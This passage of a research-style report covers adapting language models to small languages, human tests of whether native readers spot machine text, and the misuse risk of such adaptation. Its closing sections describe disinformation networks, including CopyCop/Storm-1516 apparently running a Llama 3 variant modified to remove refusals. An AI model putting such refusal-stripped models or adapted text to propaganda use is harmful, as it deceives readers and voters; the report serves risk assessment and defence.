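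A tie counts as half a win in these figures. About a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so 67.5% corresponds to roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses per 100 comparisons. Both models wrote good Norwegian, and most of the difference came from occasional lapses. For instance, the model trained on translations wrote "på en natt i mai", copying the "on" from English "on a night in May", where Norwegian has just "en natt i mai".

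To test more variants, the team trained an automatic scorer on pairs of better and worse Norwegian. It agreed with the raters on 85.5% of the pairs where they had a clear preference. The team then repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39 to 84 out of 100, but the models trained with them all scored between 92 and 94, and judge fluency had almost no correlation with model fluency (0.067). The scorer was built from NorMistral, so it may favour NorMistral's style, although it ranked the three models in the main test in the same order as the human raters.

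Even a little translated data does harm. On the same scorer, the final score fell from 94.2 to 91.0 when the 1,000 English conversations in the second stage were replaced with a translation. It fell from 94.2 to 92.8 when the model went through the English conversations four times instead of once. Models trained directly on translated answers scored 85.7 when the largest translation model was used and 68.2 when the smallest was used. Translated data should therefore do more harm in languages with worse translators than Norwegian has.

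In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) first trained models to write out their reasoning in Greek, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results. The models still reasoned in the language of the question 98.2% of the time, despite having had far more practice in English. This figure measures the choice of language, not the quality of the Greek, but it also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't change habits the reward doesn't depend on.

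### How much native text the method requires

The Norwegian result depends heavily on the first stage. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (*Small Languages, Big Models*, 2024) built NorMistral by training the base version of Mistral Nemo on about 24 billion words of Norwegian. They repeated that text and added English, program code and related languages to reach 250 billion tokens, and training took 55,000 processor-hours. At NorMistral's 1.22 tokens per word, the Norwegian text comes to about 29 billion tokens before repetition, over 700 times as many as in the 40,000 Italian articles.

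NorMistral also learned some Northern Sámi from only 40 million words. Its score for translating short sentences from English rose from 6.5 to 50.4, though the team warns that measuring its proficiency would require much better tests. The later reinforcement learning experiment covered only Bokmål, the main written standard of Norwegian. There is no evidence yet that the third stage works when the first stage has left the model with poor grammar.

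*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, also found that native text matters most. In models that had no Basque instruction data, training on a Basque corpus raised accuracy by up to 12 points and ratings from human comparisons by over 300 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. Models that started from a base already adapted to Basque gained little from the same corpus and sometimes got worse.

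### Having a larger model write the data

A builder without billions of words of text in the target language can have a large model write both the requests and the answers. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) automated this for 54 languages, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. The program prompts the teacher for topics and everyday situations, then for requests about them in the target language, and finally for answers. It also has the teacher write tasks about real web pages in the language and translate up to 15,000 English conversations. This produces 34,000 to 50,000 examples per language, and the student model, IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4 Micro, trains on them once.

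The whole process costs less than $50 per language. Generating 10 to 50 million tokens at $0.60 per million costs $6 to $30, and one to five hours of training at $1.30 an hour adds at most $6.50.

Averaged over the languages each test covers, scores rose by 9.9 points in reading comprehension, 13.1 in translation into the target language and only 1.9 in general knowledge. The gains were largest where the student had been weak. The table shows scores out of 100 for translation from English.

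| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maori | 11.3 | 36.7 |
| Swahili | 20.1 | 38.8 |
| Amharic | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Telugu | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 36.5 |

In Telugu, the trained model beat the original on only one of five tests. Its Amharic score rose sevenfold, but it was still useless for translation. The amount of data also mattered. With about 6.5 million tokens per language, no mixture of examples raised the average translation score above the original model's, while the full sets of 23 to 77 million tokens raised it by half.

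None of this shows that the models write naturally. One native speaker each of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba, all members of the team, mostly preferred the new model's answers to the original's. But they were choosing the better answer rather than the more fluent one, and the original model was a weak baseline. Devine and colleagues warn that their method can spread translationese and foreign cultural norms, and that it will fail for any language the teacher model can't handle.

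How well the teacher model writes the language matters more than whether people or models write the requests. In *Synthetic Instruction Generation for Low-Resource Nordic Languages*, Stenlund, Simonsen and colleagues (2026) paired model-written answers with either human-written or model-written requests. In the largest Nordic languages, native speakers rated the resulting models about equally. In Icelandic, where the teacher was weaker, the quality of the answers dropped sharply. A teacher's general ability does not reliably predict its fluency. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a native speaker rated samples of Tagalog training data from several models. Teachers with better overall scores got more cultural details right but did not always write more fluently.

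Human checking can catch some of this. For *Soro*, the Tajik model, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 school-style examples based on authentic Tajik sources. Native speakers reviewed several hundred, found few defects, and corrected or removed the bad examples. Native text is scarcer in Wolof, so *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used public instruction sets translated with Google Translate, mixed with native and bilingual material. Two native speakers rated 50 sentences, and the paper considers the translated data imperfect but usable. Given Kunz's results, 50 sentences is enough to expose a bad translator but probably not a slightly unnatural one.

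Another option is to take text originally written in the target language by people, such as a recipe or an article, and have a model write a request that the text would answer well. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) lists this among the alternatives to direct translation. The answers contain no translationese, and the model writing the requests needs only to understand the language. But the answers can cover only what people have already written, and a news article is seldom a good reply to a question.

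### One language or several

Chen and colleagues compared tuning a separate model for each language with tuning one model for all of them, using the same total computation. With LoRA, the single-language models did better in only two of 30 comparisons, which covered five base models of about 7 billion parameters and six test languages. When they trained all the weights, the results were mixed. A smaller multilingual training set, which took no more computation than tuning for one language, also worked fairly well across all the languages.

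Tuning only on English was much less reliable, because the models often answered in the wrong language. Samuel and colleagues saw the same problem after tuning on their 1,000 English conversations, but the penalty for English answers removed it within 50 steps of reinforcement learning. English-only data is therefore a reasonable start only if a later stage corrects the language.

The 2024 comparison provides little evidence about fluency, because all the non-English training data was translated and GPT-3.5 scored the answers as a whole. It is still useful to developers who want one assistant for several languages and can accept some translationese.

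### Rewarding the right meaning

Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that needs no judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on Tibetan headlines and on translation between Tibetan and Chinese. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable output. After that, a separate model converted each new output and a reference text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the similarity s between the two. The reward was

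R = 1.5 × R_sim + 1.0 × R_lang.

R_sim is zero when the similarity s is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is above. With a threshold of 0.5, a similarity of 0.75 would give a reward of 0.5. R_lang is 1 if the output is all in the right script and 0 if it mixes languages. In a variant that also rewarded word overlap with the reference, removing R_lang cut the average similarity from 0.62 to 0.23, because the model began to mix Tibetan and Chinese.

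Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on the same translation data. The reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, and the supervised model scored 41.8. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, preferred the reinforcement-learning model's headlines 51.2% to 35.1%, but the supervised model's translations 59.2% to 33.5%. No Tibetan reader rated the headlines or translations, so the judge's preference is weak evidence that the headlines are good Tibetan.

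This reward may not protect fluency, because a stiff sentence and a natural one with the same meaning earn about the same. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) describes a similar method that can make the wording worse, and adds a short round of supervised training on translated pairs to repair it. Grammar-based rewards have their own problems. In *SAGA* (2026), rewarding a small model for Swedish sentences that a grammar program could analyse raised its success rate from 87.0% to 97.5%. A model that had first gone through the same training in Danish did about as well, at 97.0%, but predicted ordinary Swedish text much better, with a perplexity of 29.7 against 41.7. Training a model on its own outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays fluent, because the reward and the starting model also matter.

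### Choosing a route

These results come from different languages and tests, so the table is a judgement and not a ranking that anyone has measured.

| Native text | Expertise and tools | Most suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of words, or a base model that already writes fluently | Engineers who can run reinforcement learning, and a judge that understands the language | A short English stage, then reinforcement learning on the model's own answers |
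| Tens of thousands of web pages or more | A large model that writes the language well, and a few native reviewers | Data written by the large model, as in *Kakugo*, with human checks |
| A good archive, but no large model that writes the language well | Native editors, and a model that can at least read the language | Requests written to fit native texts, plus some hand-written answers |
| A few thousand reference examples for one task | Engineers, and a way to measure similarity of meaning in the language | Brief supervised training, then semantic rewards |
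| Very little | Native speakers | Collect and record more text first |

Machine-translated instructions are a fallback for the middle rows. They are quick to make and teach the model to answer, and the Norwegian model trained on them still beat Mistral Nemo for fluency in 87.5% of comparisons. They suit a tool that looks up bus times better than one that writes for a newspaper. Merging the adapted model with the developer's own instruction-tuned version takes even less work and restored some abilities in Gemma 2. It is worth trying first, although its effect on fluency is unknown.

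A builder comparing two routes should train each more than once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Greek model three times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any difference they had found between datasets or training recipes. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version. The output of all four models they trained was judged more grammatical, an improvement that could not be seen from accuracy scores alone.

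## Testing whether native readers accept the output

Most of the measurements described so far are automatic, so they can't show whether native speakers would accept a model's writing as good or as human. Finding out requires readers who speak the language.

### Why test scores don't measure fluency

Many benchmarks for small languages are multiple-choice or classification tests, in which the model writes almost nothing. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina adapted six text-generating models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. DistilGPT2, a very small English model, scored 69 out of 100 at telling news from analysis, and Mistral 7B scored 71. But when three native speakers rated the models' writing from 1 to 5, DistilGPT2 averaged 1.75 and Mistral 2.52.

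Perplexity was even more misleading. GPT-2 medium had the best perplexity of the six models but the worst writing, with an average rating of 1.36. Part of the reason is its tokenizer, which splits a Bashkir word into 7.8 pieces on average. Bits per byte, which corrects for this, ranked YandexGPT-5-Lite, a Russian-language model, first, as the readers did. But it also ranked GPT-2 medium above two smaller related models whose writing the readers preferred.

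The remaining disagreement probably arises because developers measure loss on text written by people, so the model always continues from correct Bashkir. When it generates text, it continues from its own words, and one slip into English makes another more likely. By an automatic count, 73% of the tokens that GPT-2 medium generated were not Bashkir, compared with about 40% for Mistral and YandexGPT.

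Loss measured before adaptation is an even weaker guide. *Family Matters* (2025) describes small models trained on a Scandinavian language before Faroese. The Swedish-trained models were at first little or no better at predicting Faroese than English-only ones, but were among the best after fine-tuning with LoRA. A builder can still use loss to rule out hopeless base models, but should compare the rest after a short training run.

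Language models can rate thousands of texts cheaply, but they may not know the language well enough to judge it. Arabov and Khaybullina compared average scores from three judge models with average scores from native Bashkir readers. The rank correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and only 0.16 for language correctness. With a sample of 100 texts, a correlation of 0.16 could easily be chance. The judge models scored GPT-2 base slightly higher than YandexGPT for language correctness (2.66 against 2.56), while the readers scored YandexGPT much higher (3.82 against 2.33).

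A judge's reliability also varies a lot between languages. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), which covers six languages, the judge's fluency scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 for Acehnese but 0.15 for Hitu. Some of the Vietnamese and Javanese texts sounded unnatural to native speakers even though every word was in the dictionary.

Judges can also fail for reasons unrelated to language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a software bug had put a stray marker before some of their model's answers, which led the judge to reject correct ones. With the bug fixed, an apparent loss from fine-tuning turned into a gain. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that judges tend to overrate text from the same model and recommends human ratings for at least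 a small part of the data.

### Setting up a reader test

The readers should be native speakers of the exact variety the model is supposed to write, and they need clear instructions. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) reports that ten linguists, all native speakers of Kanuri, rated the same 400 sentences from four models. One of the models, GPT-4o, wrote good Hausa, a larger language of the same region, instead of Kanuri, and some of the linguists still gave it high marks. Most languages in that project had only two or three reviewers, so one reviewer making this mistake could have decided the result. Including a few texts in a neighbouring language would show which readers are following the instructions.

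The test must also include real texts. All 100 texts in the Bashkir test came from models, so YandexGPT's 3.82 for language might be close to the mark a Bashkir journalist would have received or far below it. The real and synthetic texts should match in topic, length and layout, and the readers shouldn't know how many of each there are.

Readers who can't tell human from synthetic text will still be right some of the time, and how often depends on the mix. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a native speaker sorted 900 Arabic tweets, two thirds of them synthetic. The reader was right 50.1% of the time, while answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. Separate figures for each kind of text are clearer. The reader recognised 64% of the human tweets and about 43% of the synthetic ones, and the average of the two, 54%, can be fairly compared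 with a chance level of 50%.

The number of texts limits how precise the result can be. If readers judge n texts and are right about a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 texts and 5 with 400. Having more readers judge the same 100 texts makes the verdict on each text more reliable, but those texts may still be unusually easy or hard.

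Agreement between readers shows whether they are judging the same thing. For choices between categories, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of reader pairs who agree about a text, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. If pairs agree 60% of the time and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are related statistics for marks on a scale, and they also reach 1 when agreement is perfect. Arabov and Khaybullina report alphas between 0.69 and 0.77, just above the usual minimum of 0.667.

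Low agreement among readers on grammar suggests that the instructions are vague or that some readers aren't competent, but when they disagree on authorship, it may only mean that the texts are convincing, because people who are guessing agree no more often than they would by chance.

Grammar, naturalness, style and factual accuracy need separate marks, since a text can do well on one and badly on another. The Swedish phrase copied from "let us take a look" is grammatical but unnatural. Text that reads naturally can still be in the wrong style for its setting. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often wrote Japanese news in the polite *desu/masu* style, where newspapers use the plainer *dearu*. Someone also has to check names, numbers and events against other sources, because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

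Describing each mark in words helps. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) includes a rating sheet for Estonian customer-service chats. Raters first judge whether the content makes sense, then separately rate how fluent the Estonian is, from 3 down to 0. A chat gets 3 if fluent speakers could have written it and 2 if it has one or two odd wordings or grammar mistakes. The description for 0 is "Reading this gave me an aneurysm." Because the fluency mark combines grammar and naturalness, a builder couldn't use it to tell translationese from wrong endings.

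Guesses about authorship can't replace these quality marks. Wang and colleagues also asked some of their readers which version they preferred, and the readers chose the human one only about half the time. For Arabic tweets and Russian and Arabic summaries, where readers were less sure which text was which, they preferred a synthetic version in at least two thirds of cases. A builder mostly needs the quality marks, while someone assessing misuse also needs the guesses about authorship. Anyone who collects both should ask about authorship last, so that suspicion doesn't affect the marks.

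### The Italian test

Puccetti and colleagues tested four versions of the first Llama: the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter models, each before and after fine-tuning on the Italian news articles. Each version had its own survey of 100 questions. For each question, readers saw the opening of a real article and a continuation, and rated whether a machine had written the continuation on a five-point scale from "certainly human-written" to "certainly machine-generated". In half the questions the continuation was real, so guessing would score 50%. The articles covered national politics, general news such as climate disasters, and international events.

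The team recruited 93 native Italian speakers, with an average age of 32, through Prolific. Each session had 20 questions and took eight and a half minutes on average, or about 25 seconds per question. Five people rated each continuation, and the team counted the verdict as "machine" if their average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. At $9.68 an hour, paying the readers for one survey cost about $34, so for a language with many speakers online, a test like this is cheaper than the fine-tuning.

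The team also examined 25 synthetic passages from each model by hand. The table shows how often the readers' verdicts were right, how well the readers agreed, and how many of the 25 passages had each fault.

| | 7B, original | 7B, fine-tuned | 65B, original | 65B, fine-tuned | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 83.2% | 69.5% | 73.7% | 64.2% | |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | |
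| No obvious language fault | 6 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 46 |
| Unnatural Italian | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Ungrammatical | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Switches language | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Contradicts the opening | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Fine-tuning made both models harder to identify. The fine-tuned 7B model was slightly harder to identify than an original model nine times its size. With 100 questions per survey, each accuracy has a margin of error of seven to nine points. The drop in accuracy of nearly 14 points for the smaller model is unlikely to be chance. The 9.5-point drop for the larger model could be chance if considered alone, but both models moved in the same direction. Readers still did better than guessing in every survey. When the team used each survey's average rating as the cut-off instead of the midpoint, the accuracies barely changed, at 85.3%, 73.7%, 72.6% and 65.3%.

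Similar results had already been reported in English by 2024. Puccetti and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported accuracies of between 52% and 76% for 200-word news articles by GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. The new finding was that a small fine-tuning set could bring an English-centred model into the same range in Italian. Both Llama models are now several generations old, so their figures are best treated as historical results, not an estimate of what current models can do.

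### What fine-tuning changed

The most visible change was that the fine-tuned models stayed in Italian. The original 65B model began one passage in Italian, as a report on migrants arriving on Lampedusa, and then switched to English with "38 migrants - mostly from Tunisia". Readers mentioned such switches as a sign of machine writing, which may be why they agreed with each other more about the original models.

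The switches probably don't explain the whole effect. They occurred in a fifth of the passages examined from the original 7B model, and half of all continuations were synthetic, so about a tenth of the questions would have had one. Even if readers had caught every switch before fine-tuning and only guessed at those passages afterwards, accuracy would have fallen by 5 points rather than the observed 14. However, only 25 passages were examined per model, so the true share of switches could be much higher or lower.

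Some of the remaining drop is likely due to news style. The fine-tuned passages introduce officials with their titles, quote them and give exact figures, as newspapers do. The smaller model made no fewer grammatical errors than before and contradicted the opening more often, yet readers found its output much harder to identify. The larger model's language did improve, with unnatural phrasing falling from seven passages to one and the number of passages without an obvious language fault rising from 11 to 20. It was presumably better at Italian to begin with, and fine-tuning made it use that ability more consistently.

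Neither model became reliable about facts. Both the real article and the fine-tuned 65B model's version begin with the same text about Lampedusa, which says that the people housed at a reception centre include "the three...". The real article continues with the only survivors of a shipwreck, but the model continued with three children who had died during the landing and so could not have been housed there. Another generated passage described an invented "minister for Migrants and People's Roads" going to Paris to meet four members of the French government. The fine-tuned 7B model described a storm over Milan, in northern Italy, that had damaged 304,363 crops in the centre and south of the country. A careful reader can easily spot some of these errors, but Puccetti and colleagues found that others would need a separate check.

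### How far the Italian result reaches

The 64% is the accuracy of a panel of five, but someone who comes across an article online reads it alone. If five readers are equally good and make their mistakes independently, each needs to be right only about 58% of the time for the majority to be right 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because the team averaged ratings instead of counting votes, and the readers probably shared some mistakes. But it suggests that a single reader would have done worse than the panel.

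The readers also knew that a machine might have written the text. Ordinary readers have no such warning and may not think about authorship, but they can read for longer than 25 seconds, see the rest of the site and look up the story elsewhere. The survey therefore measures whether people can tell, when asked, if a machine wrote a short passage, which is a narrower question than whether a fake news site would fool them.

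Each real opening made the model's task easier by giving it a topic, some names, a tone and a few dozen words of professional Italian to imitate. Someone running a fake site might have only a headline. Puccetti and colleagues left that case to later work, along with stories that make striking claims, which readers might doubt more. They selected readers only by native language, so the results don't show how education or occupation affects accuracy.

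Italian was also a favourable language because Llama had already learned a good deal of it in pretraining. The software detectors the team tried did better than the readers, but under conditions that would be hard to reproduce in practice.

### The Walliserdeutsch test

Kucharavy and colleagues chose a much harder case, Walliserdeutsch, a Swiss dialect with no standard spelling. They recruited four native speakers and four French speakers at a college in Valais, the canton that is home to both groups. The French speakers generally recognise the dialect but can't read or write it.

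Each native speaker wrote three short stories of the kind people post on social media. After a short tutorial on prompting, both groups tried to produce more with Llama 2 70B. One native speaker couldn't get an acceptable story from it. Separately, a French-speaking expert fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 texts in the dialect and generated stories with both the fine-tuned model and the original.

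The participants then rated a random selection of the stories, excluding their own. They rated the quality of the dialect from 1 to 6, as in Swiss schools, and their confidence that the author was human from −2 to +2. One French speaker had seen texts with the authors' names attached and had to drop out, which left three. The table gives the intraclass correlation as the measure of agreement. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

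| | Four native speakers | Three French-speaking neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on quality | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Agreement on authorship | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Real texts against other synthetic texts | p below 0.005 | p between 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Real texts against the fine-tuned model's, quality | p below 0.005 | no significant difference |
| Real texts against the fine-tuned model's, authorship | p between 0.01 and 0.05 | no significant difference |

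The native speakers gave the fine-tuned model low marks for quality, and as a group they rated its texts as less likely to be human. But two of the four were as confident of a human author as they were for texts by other native speakers. A likely reason, according to a native speaker who went through the samples with the team, is that the main fault in the more convincing texts was words from Standard German and other Swiss dialects, which people who write Walliserdeutsch often mix in too. One of these texts, the life story of a hotel manager, also uses nearly the same sentence about leaving a job in Zermatt and leaving one in Sydney. The less convincing texts contained combinations of words that look fine to an outsider but mean nothing to a native speaker.

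The neighbours had seen enough Walliserdeutsch to notice that the other synthetic texts lacked its idioms. The fine-tuned model reproduced some of these idioms, and the neighbours did not rate its texts significantly differently from the real ones. They barely agreed with each other in their authorship ratings, so they were probably relying on different clues, and Kucharavy and colleagues doubt that teaching people what to look for would help much.

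### Why finding no difference doesn't prove there is none

The neighbours' result is easy to overstate. Suppose each of the three neighbours rated three real texts and three from the fine-tuned model, and their authorship ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With nine ratings of each kind, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points, on a scale that spans only four. If the true average for real texts were one point higher, a test this small would fail to detect the difference about three times out of four.

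To show that the two kinds of text are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and show that the true difference is very likely smaller. If they chose half a point, and ratings varied as much as they did here, they would need about 150 ratings of each kind of text. They would also need many more than three raters, because three neighbours can't show how French speakers in Valais would react in general, however many ratings they give.

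Kucharavy and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough because it gave low p-values. That is a fair defence of the differences they found, but not of the comparison where they found none. To show that fine-tuning made the texts more convincing to the neighbours, they would need to compare the fine-tuned model's texts directly with the other synthetic ones. It isn't enough that one comparison reached significance and another didn't. The result for native speakers is also uncertain. If two of four readers are confused, the share of all speakers who would be confused could plausibly be from 7% to 93%.

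The experiment shows that 15 texts were enough to produce some passages that some native speakers took for human writing. The finding is modest, but it matters because the original models had failed in this dialect even when native speakers wrote the prompts.

### Later tests in Italian, Kazakh and Bashkir

In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, including Puccetti, 19 native speakers of nine languages identified the human text with an average accuracy of 87.6%, which seems at first to contradict the earlier Italian result. All 19 were researchers or students who worked with language models. In Italian, one reader compared real local crime stories with synthetic ones written from the same headlines. The reader's accuracy was 88% against text from Anita, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned for Italian, 99.7% against the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 100% against GPT-4o.

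This reader had several advantages over the people in the 2024 surveys, being an expert who saw a real and a synthetic article side by side after looking at labelled examples. The two larger models' output was also recognisable by its layout, since it always put the headline between double asterisks and named the city first. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) warns that reader studies differ in genre, readers, presentation, language and model, so explaining the gaps between their results is mostly guesswork.

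The comparison between the three models is more informative, because the reader and headlines were the same. Anita, the smallest model and the one adapted to Italian, was the hardest to identify. But when the team rewrote the prompts to describe how human articles differ from synthetic ones, detection accuracy fell to 81% for Anita, 84% for Llama 3.1 and 85% for GPT-4o. Most of Anita's advantage therefore seems to have come from presentation, which a general model can also learn from instructions. Across the 13 datasets the team retested, average accuracy fell to 72.5%.

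Kazakh is closer to the languages that most need adaptation. Two readers identified encyclopaedia passages by GPT-4o with 79.7% accuracy. The passages repeatedly ended sentences with the stock phrase *bolyp tabylady* and had few dates or references to Kazakh culture. In Vietnamese, a reader scored 50.7% on encyclopaedia passages and 80.3% on news summaries. Accuracy on one kind of text therefore doesn't carry over to another, even in the same language and with the same model.

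The Bashkir test gives the most useful scores because the three readers rated grammar, coherence and language correctness separately. Arabov and Khaybullina treat the language correctness score as the measure of fluency.

| Model | Texts | Grammar | Coherence | Language correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite 8B | 11 | 2.94 | 3.09 | 3.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 2.12 | 2.18 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 9 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 3.04 |
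| DistilGPT2 | 23 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 23 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 23 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.70 |

Every model scored higher for language correctness than for grammar or coherence. The gap was widest for Phi-3-mini. Readers found its texts passable as Bashkir but mostly ungrammatical and hard to follow. YandexGPT scored significantly higher than Mistral on all three measures, probably helped by its earlier training on Russian, which shares an alphabet and many word pieces with Bashkir. The difference between Mistral and Phi-3-mini wasn't significant, but samples of 11 and 9 texts may be too small to detect one.

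### Style before competence

These tests fit the pattern seen with different amounts of training text, in which models learn style before grammar and facts. The Italian experiment is the best evidence because it measured the same models before and after fine-tuning. The smaller Llama became much harder to identify, while its grammar stayed the same and its contradictions increased. The Bashkir models were rated only after training, so their marks show a gap between style and competence but not which came first. Even that gap is uncertain, because a 3 may be easier to earn for language than for grammar, and the language mark may partly reflect whether the text was in Bashkir at all.

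A plausible reason for this order is that stock phrases, typical openings and common endings recur in almost every training text, so even a small set contains many examples of them. A particular verb form or fact may occur once or never. The model has to have learned those during pretraining, which would explain why the larger Llama gained so much more from the same 40,000 articles than the smaller one did. GPT-4o had the opposite weakness when writing Japanese news articles. It had learned a great deal of Japanese but hadn't been trained to write like a newspaper, and it often wrote in the wrong style.

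The choice of readers matters because people who recognise a language but don't speak it can judge little besides its style, and native speakers who read quickly may also rely on style. A builder who tests a model on non-speakers, or gives readers only a few seconds per text, will probably overestimate how well it writes. Someone assessing misuse has to test the text on the people it is meant to deceive, who may accept writing that an editor in the language would reject.

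## Judging how much easier adaptation makes misuse

A reader test can show that adapted text passes as human, but the harm depends on what someone does with the text and what they could have done without it. The marginal risk of adaptation is the difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with an adapted model − expected harm with the best alternative.

The alternative may be a hosted chatbot (one that a company runs on its own servers, such as ChatGPT), an open-weight model exactly as downloaded, a hired writer, or plain copying. Five questions help to estimate the difference:

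1. What harm would the text do?
2. Who would use it, and with what money and skills?
3. What has stopped them until now?
4. What else could they use?
5. Would better text change the outcome?

The third question matters so much because the same cheap model can greatly increase one kind of misuse and barely affect another, depending on how much of a campaign's cost is writing. If writing makes up a share f of the cost and the model makes it free, the same budget pays for 1/(1 − f) times as many campaigns. That is five times as many if writing takes 80% of the budget, but only 3% more if it takes 3%.

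### Content farms

Writing is a large part of a content farm's costs. Suppose, for illustration, that advertising earns $1 per thousand views and a hired writer charges $5 an article. Each article then needs 5,000 views to cover the writer's fee, or one view from every twentieth speaker of Walliserdeutsch. In the earlier cost example, a model wrote 10,000 Burmese articles for $756. With another $100 for fine-tuning, each article costs under 9 cents and needs 86 views to cover that cost. An automated content farm could therefore, in principle, support itself in a language with too few speakers to cover the cost of hired writers.

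The operators still have to bring visitors to the pages. The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026) summarises an investigation by the research group CheckFirst and journalists from seven countries. They collected data on 45,931 advertising transactions between January and October 2026 and found that the sites' operators used fake social media accounts to drive traffic and earn advertising income. Accounts that attract French readers are of little use for attracting Latvian ones, so operators have to redo part of this work for each language.

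A small language also limits how much a farm can earn. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of 26 channels that published political videos in just two languages, English and Russian. An owner who can produce content for the same cost in any language will usually pick one with a big audience. Small languages become attractive mainly if the big ones are crowded, or if searches in the small language return so few pages that a new site easily reaches the top.

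Content farms that publish recipes or rewritten sports news also have little to hide, so they can use a hosted chatbot. Adapting an open model helps them only in languages that hosted chatbots write badly.

### What AI changed at one propaganda site

Influence operations used to need many writers. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak around the 2016 US election. Smaller groups could reuse text instead. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that repeatedly share a single human-written message, which works because repetition makes a claim seem truer.

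*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares one operation before and after it adopted AI. The operation, DC Weekly, was a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from partisan sites and replaced the source's name with its own. From 20 September it used GPT-3, a model hosted by OpenAI, to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. An article from the first day included a note naming the model.

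The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the change, and covered a wider range of topics. To test the effect on readers, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the articles' main claim. Persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the periods, and readers found the site equally credible in both.

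So AI increased the amount of propaganda without making each article more effective. But the older articles were a strong comparison, since people fluent in English had written them and DC Weekly could copy them for free. Someone starting a similar site in Somali would have far fewer slanted articles to copy, so a model that wrote good Somali might make a bigger difference there. The survey covered only English, and other things at DC Weekly may have changed when its software did.

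### CopyCop and Storm-1516

DC Weekly published several invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Investigators now attribute that story to Storm-1516, the best-documented influence operation to have used an open-weight model. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Insikt Group, the research team at the security company Recorded Future, treats Storm-1516 and CopyCop as two names for one network. Other researchers use Storm-1516 for the operation that makes up the stories and CopyCop for the websites that publish them.

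Insikt Group counted over 300 new websites in the first nine months of 2025. At least 141 posed as French media, 94 targeted Germany and 35 posed as local American outlets. A fictional fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Insikt Group considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

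Most of the model-written text is ordinary-looking news, rewritten from real outlets, that fills the sites while people prepare the fabricated stories the sites exist to spread. When Recorded Future published its findings, only six of the 35 American sites had carried a fabricated story or been mentioned on social media.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the operators run their own model. A server linked to Dougan had a login page for software used with self-hosted models, and a television interview with him showed a script for running one. One CopyCop article contained leftover model output that listed January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Dougan had also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. Insikt Group concluded from this evidence that the network was probably using one of two public versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other people had modified to remove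 refusals. The exact version remains uncertain because a model's statements about its own training are unreliable.

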